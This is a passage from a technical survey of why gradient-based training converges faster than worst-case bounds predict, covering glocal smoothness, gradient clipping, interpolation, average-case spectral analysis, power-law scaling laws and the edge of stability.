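When every M_t equals L, the bound is the textbook L·D²/(2T). But flat steps, where M_t is small, add far more to the sum. If 50 of 100 steps have M_t = L and the other 50 have M_t = L/100, the bound is about 50 times lower than the textbook one.

Choosing the learning rate from M_t is circular, because M_t depends on where the step ends, which depends on the learning rate. For quadratics, Mishkin and colleagues solve for the matching learning rate exactly and get gᵀg/gᵀHg, which exact line search also gives. For other convex functions they use the Polyak learning rate, a constant times (f(x) − f*)/‖∇f(x)‖². It achieves the same bound up to a factor of 6 for every valid M at once, without computing any of them, but it requires knowing the lowest loss f*.

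The experiments tested the bounds on logistic regression, a linear model for classification, with small public datasets. On one dataset the new bounds were about ten times tighter than those based on L. On another, the bound for the Polyak learning rate dropped sharply just when the run sped up. The experiments also included 20 random quadratics with L = 1000, run for 20,000 steps. There the adapted learning rates started well above 2/L, converged much faster than a learning rate of 1/L, and settled near 2/L. They probably settled there because steps longer than 2/L amplify the errors in steep directions, which turns the gradient towards those directions and raises the curvature along the gradient.

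*Glocal Smoothness* (Fox, Mishkin and colleagues, 2025) points out a serious drawback of such a bound. The values M_t come from one run of one method. Another method follows a different path and encounters different curvatures, so comparing two path-dependent bounds does not show which method is better. Such a bound is also hard to compare with the guarantee for Nesterov's accelerated method, which contains √L.

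### Glocal smoothness

Fox and colleagues answer this objection with a condition on the function alone. A function is glocally (L, L*, δ)-smooth, for "global-local", if it is L-smooth everywhere and L*-smooth on the set of weights whose excess loss is at most δ. If f is also μ-strongly convex, gradient descent with exact line search reduces the excess loss from Δ₀ to ε within

(L/μ) log(Δ₀/δ) + (L*/μ) log(δ/ε)

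steps, with natural logarithms. The proof has two phases. Until the excess loss reaches δ, the usual guarantee with L applies. After that each step does at least as well as a step with η = 1/L*. One might worry that such a long step could leave the flat region, where L* no longer holds. Fox and colleagues rule this out. Along the line of the step, the loss cannot rise before the slope has reached zero. Inside the region the slope changes by at most L* per unit of distance, so a step with η = 1/L* ends before the slope can turn positive.

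If L/μ = 1000, L*/μ = 40, Δ₀ = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the old bound is 1000 × log(10⁶), or about 13,800 steps. The new bound is 1000 × log(100) + 40 × log(10⁴), which is about 4,600 + 370, or roughly 5,000 steps. Most of these steps go into reaching the flat region, so even L* = 0 would leave a bound of 4,600. The benefit grows at higher accuracy, because each further tenfold reduction of the loss takes 92 steps under the new bound instead of 2,300.

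Gradient descent with the constant learning rate 1/L gains nothing from L*, because its steps never lengthen. The same is true of the common backtracking rule that reduces the learning rate whenever a step fails to lower the loss enough, but never increases the rate again. A rule that also tries longer steps comes close to exact line search, and the Polyak and AdGD learning rates match exact line search up to constants. None of these adaptive rules needs L, L* or δ as an input. The bound therefore holds for every δ, so one can pick the δ that makes it lowest.

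Logistic regression shows why L* can be much smaller than L. Its Hessian is AᵀPA, where the rows of A are the training examples and P is a diagonal matrix with entries p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Each entry is at most ¼, reached at p = ½, which gives the standard estimate L = ‖A‖²/4. Once the model is at least 99 percent sure of its answer on every example, each entry is below 0.01 and the curvature is at most about ‖A‖²/100, so gradient descent can take steps 25 times larger. If a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, L* is at most δ‖A‖², so the permitted learning rate grows without limit as the loss falls.

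Steps that are 25 times larger don't make training 25 times faster, though, because the curvature also shrinks in the flat directions as the predictions become certain. With separable data, no positive μ exists, so the step count above does not apply. Line search still helps on such data, as in the one-variable calculation at the start of this section. *Armijo Line-search Can Make (Stochastic) Gradient Descent Provably Faster* (2025) proves this for a class of losses that includes logistic regression, using a practical line search instead of an exact one.

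Bounds for different methods can be compared because L, L* and δ are properties of the function. Ignoring constant factors, Nesterov's method with η = 1/L needs √(L/μ) log(Δ₀/ε) steps, which is about 440 with the numbers above, compared with 5,000 for line search. Line search would have the worse bound even if the whole run lay in the flat region, because L*/μ = 40 is larger than √1000 ≈ 32. Its bound is better only if L* is below √(Lμ) and the flat region is large. On four logistic regression problems, Fox and colleagues found that line search beat the accelerated method on two, beat gradient descent with η = 1/L but not the accelerated method on another, and made little difference on the last. The worst case that de Klerk and colleagues computed for line search is still proportional to L/μ, so it cannot explain the two problems where line search beat the accelerated method.

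### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Glocal smoothness requires a finite global L, which neural networks lack. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, instead let the curvature limit vary with the gradient. A function is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖.

The function x⁴ has no finite L, since its curvature 12x² grows without limit, but its curvature is always at most L₀ + L₁ times the size of its gradient, with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. Zhang and colleagues proposed this condition after seeing the sharpness rise and fall with the gradient while they trained a language model with clipping. They saw no such link in the default training of an image classifier.

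Under this condition a safe learning rate is about 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖). This is close to the constant 1/L₀ when the gradient is small and to 1/(L₁‖∇f(x)‖) when it is large, so a step with a large gradient moves the weights about 1/L₁, whatever the gradient's exact size. Gradient clipping does almost exactly this by applying a constant learning rate and shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold down to the threshold. *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) uses the learning rate 1/L₀ with the threshold L₀/L₁, and reports earlier experiments in which L₀ was thousands of times smaller than the global L.

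For x⁴ these settings are a learning rate of 1/16 and a threshold of 16. From x = 100, clipped gradient descent moves one unit at a time and reaches x = 1 after 99 steps. Without clipping, a constant learning rate has to be small enough for the curvature at the start, which is 120,000. With η = 1/120,000, gradient descent needs about 15,000 steps to reach x = 1, because that learning rate is far too small once x is small.

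Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for non-convex functions. Let M be the largest gradient at any weights whose loss is no higher than the initial loss. Then a fixed learning rate may need a number of steps proportional to L₁MΔ₀/(ε² log M) to reach a gradient of size ε. With clipping, the bound is L₀Δ₀/ε² plus a term that does not depend on ε, and M does not appear in it. Clipping's advantage can be arbitrarily large, but only after a poor initialization. An inequality in Fox and colleagues' paper shows that M is at most 4L₁Δ₀ + 2√(L₀Δ₀) under a common variant of the condition, so a huge gradient requires a huge initial loss. For convex functions with noisy gradients, *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) also finds that L₁ adds only a separate term to the number of steps with clipping.

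*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) uses a related condition to explain why schedules start with small learning rates. The condition is that the curvature is at most H₀ + H₁(f(x) − f*), which holds for every (L₀, L₁)-smooth function. The loss is highest at the start of training, so the safe learning rate is lowest then and rises as the loss falls. The paper's example is a network with two weights, u and v, and one training example. In its simplest form, the loss is (1 − uv)². If both weights start equal and close to 0, the sharpness falls from about 2 to 1 by the time uv = ½, which fits warmup.

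After that point, however, the sharpness rises again to 4 at the solution, the sharpest point on the whole path. So even for this tiny network, the region around the minimum is not flat. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the Huber loss is also most curved near its minimum, and that experiments have found rising sharpness in deep networks, where the learning rate also affects it. Their condition describes logistic regression well, but nobody has shown that it describes a typical network.

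### Noise that fades during training

The other worst value in the bounds is the noise. Let σ² be the average squared distance between a stochastic gradient and the full gradient at the current weights. The descent lemma guarantees that SGD lowers the loss on average if

η < (2/L) / (1 + σ²/‖∇f(x)‖²).

If the noise is as large as the gradient, so that σ² = ‖∇f(x)‖², the step-size limit is 1/L. If σ² is 99 times larger, the limit is 0.02/L. Schmidt therefore divides training into a gradient-dominated phase, in which SGD behaves like full gradient descent, and a noise-dominated phase, in which it needs smaller steps or larger batches. Textbook schedules that decrease like 1/t or 1/√t from the first step shrink the steps during the gradient-dominated phase, before SGD needs smaller ones. Practitioners cannot use the theory to tell when that phase ends, because they do not know σ² or the full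 gradient during training.

The noise-dominated phase never occurs when a model interpolates its training data, meaning that some weights x* minimize the loss on every example at once. Each example's gradient is then zero at x*, so the noise vanishes there. In least squares, for instance, the gradient on an example a with target b is (a·x − b)a, which is zero wherever the model fits that example exactly. *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* (2018) shows that for interpolating models the gradient variance is at most a constant times ‖x − x*‖².

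A short proof shows what this does to SGD. Suppose each example's loss f_i is convex and L_max-smooth, and their average f is μ-strongly convex. One step changes the squared distance to x* by

−2η∇f_i(x)·(x − x*) + η²‖∇f_i(x)‖².

Smoothness limits ‖∇f_i(x)‖² to 2L_max times the excess of f_i over its own minimum. Under interpolation, that minimum is f_i(x*), so the last term averages at most 2η²L_max(f(x) − f*). Strong convexity makes the other term at most −2η(f(x) − f*) − ημ‖x − x*‖² on average. With η = 1/L_max the excess losses cancel, and each step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − μ/L_max, so SGD with a constant learning rate converges linearly. Without interpolation, each step also adds 2η²L_max times the difference between f* and the average of the separate minima to the bound, which stops shrinking once this addition equals the reduction from the other terms.

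L_max can be much larger than L, because one unusual example can have a very steep loss. Larger batches reduce the effect of this gap on the learning rate. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) proves linear convergence for batches of m examples with the constant learning rate m/(L_max + (m − 1)L). If L_max = 100L, this learning rate is 0.01/L for single examples and about 0.5/L for batches of 100. With a million training examples, an SGD step on a batch of 100 is then about half as long as a full gradient descent step and takes one ten-thousandth of the computation. *Convergence Conditions for Stochastic Line Search Based Optimization of Over-parametrized Models* (2024) notes that interpolation also restores the 1/T rate for convex losses without strong convexity, where ordinary SGD has only 1/√T.

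### Fast convergence without convexity

The loss of an interpolating network is almost never convex, even near a solution. For example, the loss (1 − uv)² is zero wherever uv = 1. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both solutions, but halfway between them the loss is 0.32. This loss can't be strongly convex either, because a strongly convex function has at most one minimum.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition from the first section, f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ), avoids this difficulty because it requires only a large gradient wherever the loss is high. For the two-weight network, the squared gradient is 4(u² + v²) times the loss, so the condition holds at each point with μ = 2(u² + v²). It fails only at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is 1.

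A run can stay away from such points throughout. With very small learning rates, gradient descent on this loss keeps the imbalance u² − v² almost constant, and u² + v² is always at least the absolute value of the imbalance. Starting with u² − v² = 1 therefore keeps μ ≥ 2 along nearly the whole path. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same idea for two-layer linear networks of finite width. It proves that, with suitable but not tiny learning rates, the imbalance stays near its initial value and gradient descent converges linearly.

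Bassily, Belkin and Ma (*On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, 2018) proved that SGD with a constant learning rate also converges linearly when a function satisfies interpolation and the PL condition. *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (2018) showed that constant-rate SGD can match the rates of full gradient descent, including accelerated rates, under conditions that interpolation implies for common losses. Fox and colleagues' step count for exact line search also holds with PL in place of strong convexity.

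These theorems agree with at least some experiments. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a constant learning rate of 0.1. SGD with small batches and full gradient descent had nearly the same training loss over the same number of steps. But the paper points out that earlier theory matched the linear rate only for learning rates smaller than those in routine use.

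### Language models and the limits of the view

Interpolation does not hold for language models, because the text so far often does not determine the next word. If one word follows a certain context 70 percent of the time and another follows it 30 percent of the time, the best possible model assigns them those probabilities and has an average loss of 0.61. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds for the first word is −0.3 when that word comes next and +0.7 when the other one does. Even at this optimum, where the gradients average to zero, their variance is 0.21. A network could memorize a small dataset and remove this noise, but large language models see much of their text only once or a few times.

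The noise part of the view therefore explains fast training for some image classifiers and other models that fit their data exactly, but not for language models. The curvature part can still apply to language models, particularly early in training. A batch of B examples divides σ² by B, which lengthens the phase in which the gradient dominates the noise. Schmidt cites batches of 3 million for GPT-3 and around 100 million for more recent language models. If the run is long enough, noise still comes to dominate, and the learning rate then has to fall or the batch has to grow.

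Local flatness and fading noise do not seem to fully explain why training beats the bounds. If they did, rules that adapt to them automatically should beat tuned schedules on neural networks, as they often do on logistic regression. Schmidt reports that stochastic line searches did well on many neural network benchmarks with near-interpolating models, but that the learning rates in one popular version eventually became so small that training broke down. A later version, which permits occasional increases in the loss, avoided this. In his experience, most methods that adjust the learning rate of SGD during training "usually work badly in practice", and the better ones still tend to do worse than a tuned schedule.

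## The view that the typical problem, not the worst one, sets the rate

The bounds of Fox, Zhang and their colleagues replace global constants with more realistic ones, but each still covers the hardest problem with those constants. Other researchers instead compute a method's average speed over a probability distribution of problems. If hard problems are rare, this average should be much closer to measured curves. The approach predates deep learning, and its best-known success is with an algorithm for linear programming.

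### The simplex method

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. The points that satisfy the constraints form a polyhedron. The simplex method, which Dantzig developed in the 1940s, moves along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice the number of moves grows about linearly with the size of the program, according to Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed programs on which it grows exponentially. Roughgarden (2019) points out in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* that the ellipsoid method cannot compete with the simplex method on real programs, even though it needs only polynomial time on every program, so the worst case is a bad guide to choosing between them.

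In the 1970s and 1980s mathematicians proved that the simplex method needs only polynomially many moves on average over random linear programs. Random programs look little like real ones, however, so this explained only part of the method's success. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) combined average-case and worst-case analysis. An opponent picks any program, and then Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs its coefficients. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected running time, even for the program that makes it longest, is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ.

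A polynomial guarantee can be far above anything a user observes. For d variables, n constraints and noise of size σ, the original smoothed bound for the simplex method was of order σ^(−30)·d^55·n^86, and for ten variables d^55 alone is 10^55. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) lowers the bound to about σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4) moves and shows that no simplex method can improve much on this dependence on σ. Halving the noise multiplies the new bound by about 1.4, compared with about a billion for the original.

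On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. On some polyhedra, even the shortest path along the edges is longer than any polynomial in the size of the program, so no simplex method that visits only exact corners can have a polynomial guarantee. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the practical relevance of this result limited, because the smallest such polyhedron has 10^(10^19) dimensions and real software slightly perturbs the constraints. Bach and colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial expected time with such perturbations.

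Smoothed analysis also shows what can go wrong when researchers choose a distribution for mathematical convenience. Bach and colleagues note that fewer than 0.1 percent of the coefficients in most practical programs are nonzero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero. In one practical program, independently changing the coefficients of a single constraint by 0.1 percent makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150 percent on average. Bach and colleagues therefore want researchers to observe real inputs and software to settle their assumptions before they start proving theorems.

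### Averaging over the spectrum

For quadratic losses the average case has an exact formula. Let

f(x) = ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*),

where H is the Hessian, which is the same at all weights. The gradient is H(x − x*), so each step of gradient descent multiplies the error x − x* by the matrix I − ηH. After T steps

x_T − x* = (I − ηH)^T (x_0 − x*).

With a learning rate that changes from step to step, the power becomes a product of factors I − η_iH. Momentum methods give other polynomials. Every first-order method with coefficients fixed in advance corresponds to a polynomial P_T of degree T such that x_T − x* = P_T(H)(x_0 − x*). The polynomial satisfies P_T(0) = 1 because the gradient is zero along a direction without curvature, and the method cannot move in that direction.

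Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the method multiplies the error by the number P_T(λ). If c_i is the starting error along the i-th eigenvector, the excess loss is therefore ½ Σ λ_i P_T(λ_i)² c_i². A worst-case analysis puts the whole starting error on the eigenvalue that makes λP_T(λ)² largest. Pedregosa and Scieur (2020), in *Average-Case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation*, instead let H and the starting error be random and independent of each other, with the error equally large on average in every direction. Write R² for the expected squared starting distance and p(λ) for the density of the eigenvalues. Then

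E‖x_T − x*‖² = R² ∫ P_T(λ)² p(λ) dλ,

E[f(x_T) − f*] = ½R² ∫ λ P_T(λ)² p(λ) dλ.

The formulas depend on the starting point only through R², on the method only through P_T, and on the problem only through p. The integrals cover the whole spectrum, while the worst-case bounds use only its two ends, L and μ.

If the eigenvalues are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η = 1, the second formula gives an expected excess loss of R²/(2(2T + 1)(2T + 2)), or about R²/(8T²). After 100 steps this is 0.000012·R², while the worst single eigenvalue, 1/201, gives 0.0009·R², about 75 times as much. The rate improves from 1/T to 1/T² because only eigenvalues of around 1/T are still slow at step T, and only about 1 in T directions has such an eigenvalue.

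The same calculation works for any spectrum without a gap above zero. If the share of eigenvalues below λ is proportional to λ^a for small λ, gradient descent with η = 1/L reduces the expected excess loss at the rate T^(−(1+a)). The rest of the spectrum affects only the early steps. When a is close to 0, a large share of the eigenvalues lies very near zero, and the rate approaches the worst-case 1/T. *Only Tails Matter* (Cunha et al., 2022) proves more generally that the concentration of eigenvalues near the edges of the spectrum determines the long-run average-case rate. It also shows that Nesterov's accelerated method is nearly optimal by this measure, so a user who knows little about the spectrum loses little by choosing it.

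A user who does know the spectrum can look for the polynomial with the smallest average error. Pedregosa and Scieur show that the best method is always gradient descent with momentum, with coefficients that depend on p. For example, if the eigenvalues follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, L is infinite, so the bounds for smooth functions do not apply. The best method then uses the learning rate 1/(T + 1) at step T and momentum that grows towards 1, and the expected squared distance to the solution is R²/(T + 1).

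### Large random problems all take the same number of steps

*Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* (Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2020) proves that on large least-squares problems, individual runs stay close to the average, and the average does not change with every detail of the data. Without both properties, an average would be of little use. The loss is ‖Ax − b‖²/(2n), where A contains n examples with d features each, and the targets b are a linear function of the features plus noise. Both n and d grow, with the ratio r = d/n fixed. The halting time is the first step at which the squared gradient falls below a chosen ε. As d grows, the probability that the halting time equals one fixed number tends to 1, for any first-order method that converges.

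That number depends on the data only through the spectrum, which is itself insensitive to details of the data. If the entries of A are independent with mean zero, equal variance and a bounded fourth moment, the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues approaches the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, whether the entries are Gaussian or random signs. For entries of variance 1, this distribution runs from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)². Given the Hessian, the variance of the squared gradient at a fixed step is of order 1/d, so the standard deviation between runs roughly halves when d quadruples.

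In their simulations with several entry distributions, the halting times approached a common limit and the spread shrank toward zero as the model grew. They also ran gradient descent 8,000 times on problems with d = 4,096 and r = 1. The standard deviation was too small to see in the plot, and a single run matched the predicted curve.

When r = 1, the smallest eigenvalues approach zero, and there is no dimension-independent linear convergence. For targets without noise, the squared gradient then shrinks at the following rates.

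| What varies | Gradient descent | Nesterov's accelerated method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst convex problem | T^(−2) | T^(−3) |
| Worst spectrum, random target | T^(−2) | T^(−3.5) |
| Random data and random target | T^(−2.5) | T^(−4) |

For gradient descent, the formulas behind the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 6.7√T, or 430 after T = 4,096 steps. A factor of 7.4 comes from the worst-case bound also covering convex functions that are not quadratic. The remaining factor, which is 58 at T = 4,096 and grows with T, comes from averaging over the spectrum.

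When the targets contain noise, the average-case rate for gradient descent becomes T^(−1.5), which looks slower than the worst-case T^(−2). But the worst-case bound also contains the squared distance D² to the solution, which grows in proportion to d because a model with as many weights as examples must move very far to fit the noise. The worst-case bound therefore stays above the average-case formula until roughly T = d², or 17 million steps for d = 4,096. By then the average-case formula no longer applies, because it assumes an infinitely large problem. In the simulations, the worst-case bound varied widely between runs because the solution's location did, while the measured gradients barely varied.

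When r is well away from 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, and the expected squared gradient shrinks at the worst-case linear rate times a factor of T^(−1.5). That factor matters little over a long run, so on these well-conditioned problems a typical run eventually converges about as fast as the worst one.

### SGD on large random problems

Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *SGD in the Large*, extended the analysis to SGD with a constant learning rate on a finite dataset. In the limit of large n and d, the loss ψ after t passes over the data follows a fixed curve, the solution of

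ψ(t) = F(t) + rγ² ∫₀ᵗ h(t − z) ψ(z) dz, with h(t) = ∫ λ² e^(−2γλt) p(λ) dλ.

Here γ is the learning rate multiplied by n, and F(t) is the loss that would remain at time t under gradient descent with tiny steps. The integral adds the effect of the noise. At each time z the steps introduce noise in proportion to the current loss ψ(z), and h gives how much of it remains at time t.

They compared the solution with SGD on problems with 1,000 examples and r = 1.2, averaging ten runs for each learning rate. The two curves overlapped at every learning rate tested. They also overlapped for a network with one hidden layer of random weights, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The predictions of a model that treats gradient noise as Gaussian with constant variance differed noticeably from the measured loss.

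The theorem also gives the largest learning rate at which SGD still converges. When each step uses a single example, this limit is 2 divided by the average squared length of an example's feature vector. At r = 1.2, the worst-case bound that Paquette and colleagues use for comparison guarantees convergence only for learning rates about 1,800 times smaller. The averaging explains little of this gap, because a worst-case theorem with a suitable assumption closes most of it. With more features than examples, the model interpolates its data, so the interpolation theorem from the previous section applies. It allows a learning rate of 1/L_max, which is half the true limit when all examples have similar lengths.

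With noisy targets and r = 1, the average excess loss of SGD falls only as 1/√t. The worst-case bound, which is of order d/t, falls faster but stays above the average loss until t is of order d².

### Power-law spectra

In the Marchenko–Pastur model, all features have the same scale. Researchers who study scaling laws, which describe how the loss of language models falls as a power of model size and training data, usually assume a spectrum with a long tail instead. Two exponents, q and s, describe the problem. The eigenvalues are λ_j = j^(−q) with q > 1, so the loss is flatter in directions with larger j. The target's energy in direction j is j^(−(1+sq)), and half of this energy is the direction's contribution to the initial loss. A larger s puts a larger share of the target's energy in the steep directions, which gradient descent learns first.

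The convergence rate follows in a few steps. Start from zero weights, without noise, and let t be the sum of the learning rates so far. Gradient descent with small steps multiplies the energy in direction j by e^(−2λ_j t), so the excess loss is

½ Σ j^(−(1+sq)) · exp(−2t·j^(−q)).

The exponential is nearly 0 when j^q is much smaller than t and nearly 1 when j^q is much larger. By time t, the method has learned the directions up to about j = t^(1/q) and has made little progress on the others. The energy in the remaining directions is the sum of j^(−(1+sq)) over j > t^(1/q), which is about t^(−s)/(sq). The loss therefore falls as t^(−s). The exponent q affects how many directions the method has learned by time t, but it cancels out of the rate.

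The 1/T bound depends on D², the sum of the squared target weights. The squared weight in direction j is the energy in that direction divided by λ_j, which is j^(−(1+q(s−1))), so D² is finite only if s > 1. In that case the bound applies, and the curve falls faster than the bound because t^(−s) falls faster than 1/t. If s ≤ 1, D is infinite and the bound gives no information, so there is no contradiction when the curve falls more slowly than 1/T for s < 1.

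The table shows both cases for q = 2, a learning rate of 1 and a million directions. The bounds use the exact worst case L·D²/(4T + 2) from Drori and Teboulle.

| Steps T | Excess loss, s = 2 | Bound, s = 2 | Excess loss, s = ½ | Bound, s = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0030 | 0.031 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000030 | 0.0031 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00031 | 0.25 |

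For s = 2, D² is 1.2 and the loss curve has a better exponent than the bound. For s = ½, D² is a million, because each of the million directions contributes 1. The bound then stays above the initial loss of 0.82 for the first 300,000 steps, while the actual loss falls by a factor of more than 1,000.

A random target also gives s = ½ when q = 2. If the starting error is equally large in every direction, as Pedregosa and Scieur assume, the squared weights do not depend on j, which requires s = 1 − 1/q. Because this is always below 1, the curve averaged over random targets should fall more slowly than 1/T on a power-law spectrum. Training can beat 1/T only if the target is better aligned with the steep directions than a random target is on average.

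A better choice of features can improve the alignment. For a given target function, the product sq is fixed, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*. If sq = 2.4, features with q = 3 give s = 0.8 and a curve that falls more slowly than 1/T, while features with q = 1.5 give s = 1.6. The features also determine the order in which gradient descent learns the parts of a function, so the same function can be easy or hard to learn.

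### Signal still to be learned and noise not yet forgotten

SGD adds noise to this picture, and the learning-rate schedule determines how much. Li and colleagues analyse SGD on the power-law model when each example is new, the labels contain noise of variance σ², and the model has M features. They also measure progress by the sum t of the learning rates, which they call intrinsic time. Their functional scaling law gives the expected loss above the unavoidable σ²/2. Up to constant factors, it is

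M^(−sq) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z)·[e(z) + σ²]·γ(z) dz,

with e(t) = (1 + t)^(−s) and K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/q)).

The first term is the energy in the directions that the model lacks, which training cannot remove. The second is the signal still to be learned, which falls as t^(−s), as in the noiseless calculation. The integral is the noise that has not yet decayed. At time z the steps inject noise in proportion to γ(z), the learning rate divided by the batch size, and the forgetting kernel K gives the fraction left after a further time t − z. Noise enters direction j in proportion to λ_j, raises the loss there in proportion to λ_j and fades as e^(−2λ_j t). K therefore decays like the sum of λ_j² e^(−2λ_j t) over all directions, which falls as t^(−(2 − 1/q)). This is the same sum as h in the SGD equation above.

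A numerical example shows why the loss often drops when the learning rate is lowered. Take q = 2, s = 1, σ² = 1 and a very large model, and ignore constant factors. With constant γ = 0.01, at t = 1,000 the signal term is 0.001 and the noise term is 0.019, so nearly all the loss is noise. Training for the same number of steps again at the same learning rate leaves the total at 0.020. If the learning rate is ten times lower for those steps, intrinsic time advances by only 100 and the signal term barely shrinks. But most of the old noise fades and the steps add little new noise, so the total falls to about 0.004. Old noise fades slowly in this model. The noise from a long phase at a constant learning rate takes 99 units of intrinsic time to fall to a tenth of its level.

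The law also predicts how the loss depends on the number of examples N when someone tunes a constant learning rate for each N. Each example advances intrinsic time by γ, so the signal term is about (γN)^(−s), and the noise term is proportional to γσ². The two balance when γ is proportional to N^(−s/(1+s)), and the loss then falls at the same rate. For s = 1, both scale as 1/√N, which matches the textbook result for SGD. The loss falls faster for easier targets, as N^(−0.75) for s = 3, and more slowly for harder ones, as N^(−0.25) for s = ⅓. In the model, decaying the learning rate at the end of training improves these exponents, and Li and colleagues rank schedules on that basis.

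Li and colleagues first tested their formula on the power-law problem itself, averaging 1,000 runs of SGD for each of three schedules: a cosine, a warmup-stable-decay shape and an unusual cyclic one. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones through all the rises and falls. Li and colleagues then used the formula to fit and predict whole loss curves from the pretraining of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, including mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each input. The formula is also nearly equivalent, after an integration by parts, to the multi-power law, which other researchers had found empirically from loss curves.

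### How far results for linear models carry over

All of these calculations concern linear models and average over distributions that researchers chose. A sceptic can object that an average over the wrong distribution is no better a guide than the worst case, and possibly a worse one, because a worst-case bound at least holds for every problem in its class.

Paquette and colleagues acknowledge that dependence on the data model is a natural criticism. They answer it with universality, meaning that the halting time does not change with the distribution of the individual entries. Their theorem also covers correlated features and networks with one random hidden layer, as well as independent features. There is also some evidence that the spectra are realistic. Pedregosa and Scieur found that the Marchenko–Pastur distribution fits the Hessian of a least-squares problem on News20, a text dataset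 with 20,000 features. Studies of neural networks have reported spectra that, like those of random matrices, have many eigenvalues near zero and a stable largest one.

But universality applies only among problems with the same limiting spectrum. Correlated features have a different spectrum from independent ones and can have a different halting time. The exponents derived in this section for the excess loss of gradient descent range from ½ to 2, depending on the density of eigenvalues near zero and on the alignment of the target. Two problems with similar eigenvalue histograms can still converge at different rates, because the rate depends on the smallest eigenvalues, which contribute least to the histogram's visible shape. So predicting the rate for a new problem requires either measuring its spectrum and target or fitting a loss curve.

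Methods tuned to a distribution can also fail just outside it. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* gives the example of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. If the group is large enough, picking the points with the most connections will find it. An opponent can defeat this method by deleting connections between the group and the other points, even though this makes the group stand out more. Similarly, momentum coefficients that are optimal for one spectrum are not guaranteed to be optimal for another.

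Fits to real loss curves address a different part of the objection, that the quadratic model leaves out everything that makes neural networks special. If a formula with a signal term and a noise term reproduces the loss of a billion-parameter language model, the missing parts evidently do not change the curve's basic shape. This is weaker evidence than the simulations on random data, where the spectrum fixed the whole curve before the run began. In a fit to a language model, the constants and exponents come from loss curves, and a decreasing power law plus a smoothed history of the learning rate can fit many smooth curves. The strongest test is to fit the formula on runs with one schedule and predict runs with another, because a wrong account of how the noise fades would then produce visible errors. Even a formula that passes this test holds only up to constant factors, so it predicts how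 the best learning rate should change with the amount of data, but the base value still has to be tuned.

The assumption of a fixed Hessian is harder to defend. Very wide networks train approximately like linear models with fixed features, which is one reason researchers study quadratics. At practical sizes, the features and the spectrum change during training, so q and s need not stay constant. The formulas also treat the eigenvalues as given before training starts, but in deep networks the learning rate affects the sharpness.

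## The view that the learning rate itself determines the curvature

Both the average-case formulas and the worst-case bounds take the curvature of the loss as given before training starts. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that this is wrong for neural networks. In its experiments, the sharpness rises during training until gradient descent becomes unstable, then stays near that level. The level depends on the learning rate, so a bound with a fixed L does not describe how the network trains.

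### The stability limit

Gradient descent on ½λx² multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature λ means λ < 2/η. If λ is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is negative, so x crosses the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. If λ is above 2/η, x lands further away each time.

On a quadratic with many variables, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues use curvatures of 20 and 1 as an example. With η = 0.09, the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and the run converges. With η = 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the run converges in the flat direction but diverges in the steep one.

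Sharpness slightly above 2/η does little harm at first. If it is 1 percent above, each step multiplies the oscillation by −1.02, so the oscillation takes about 35 steps to double in size and about 350 to grow a thousandfold.

Momentum changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η with Polyak's version and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) with Nesterov's, where β is the momentum coefficient. At the common value β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η.

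### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

The 2021 experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all training examples at every step. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With a very low learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through nearly all of training and never reached the limit of 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.

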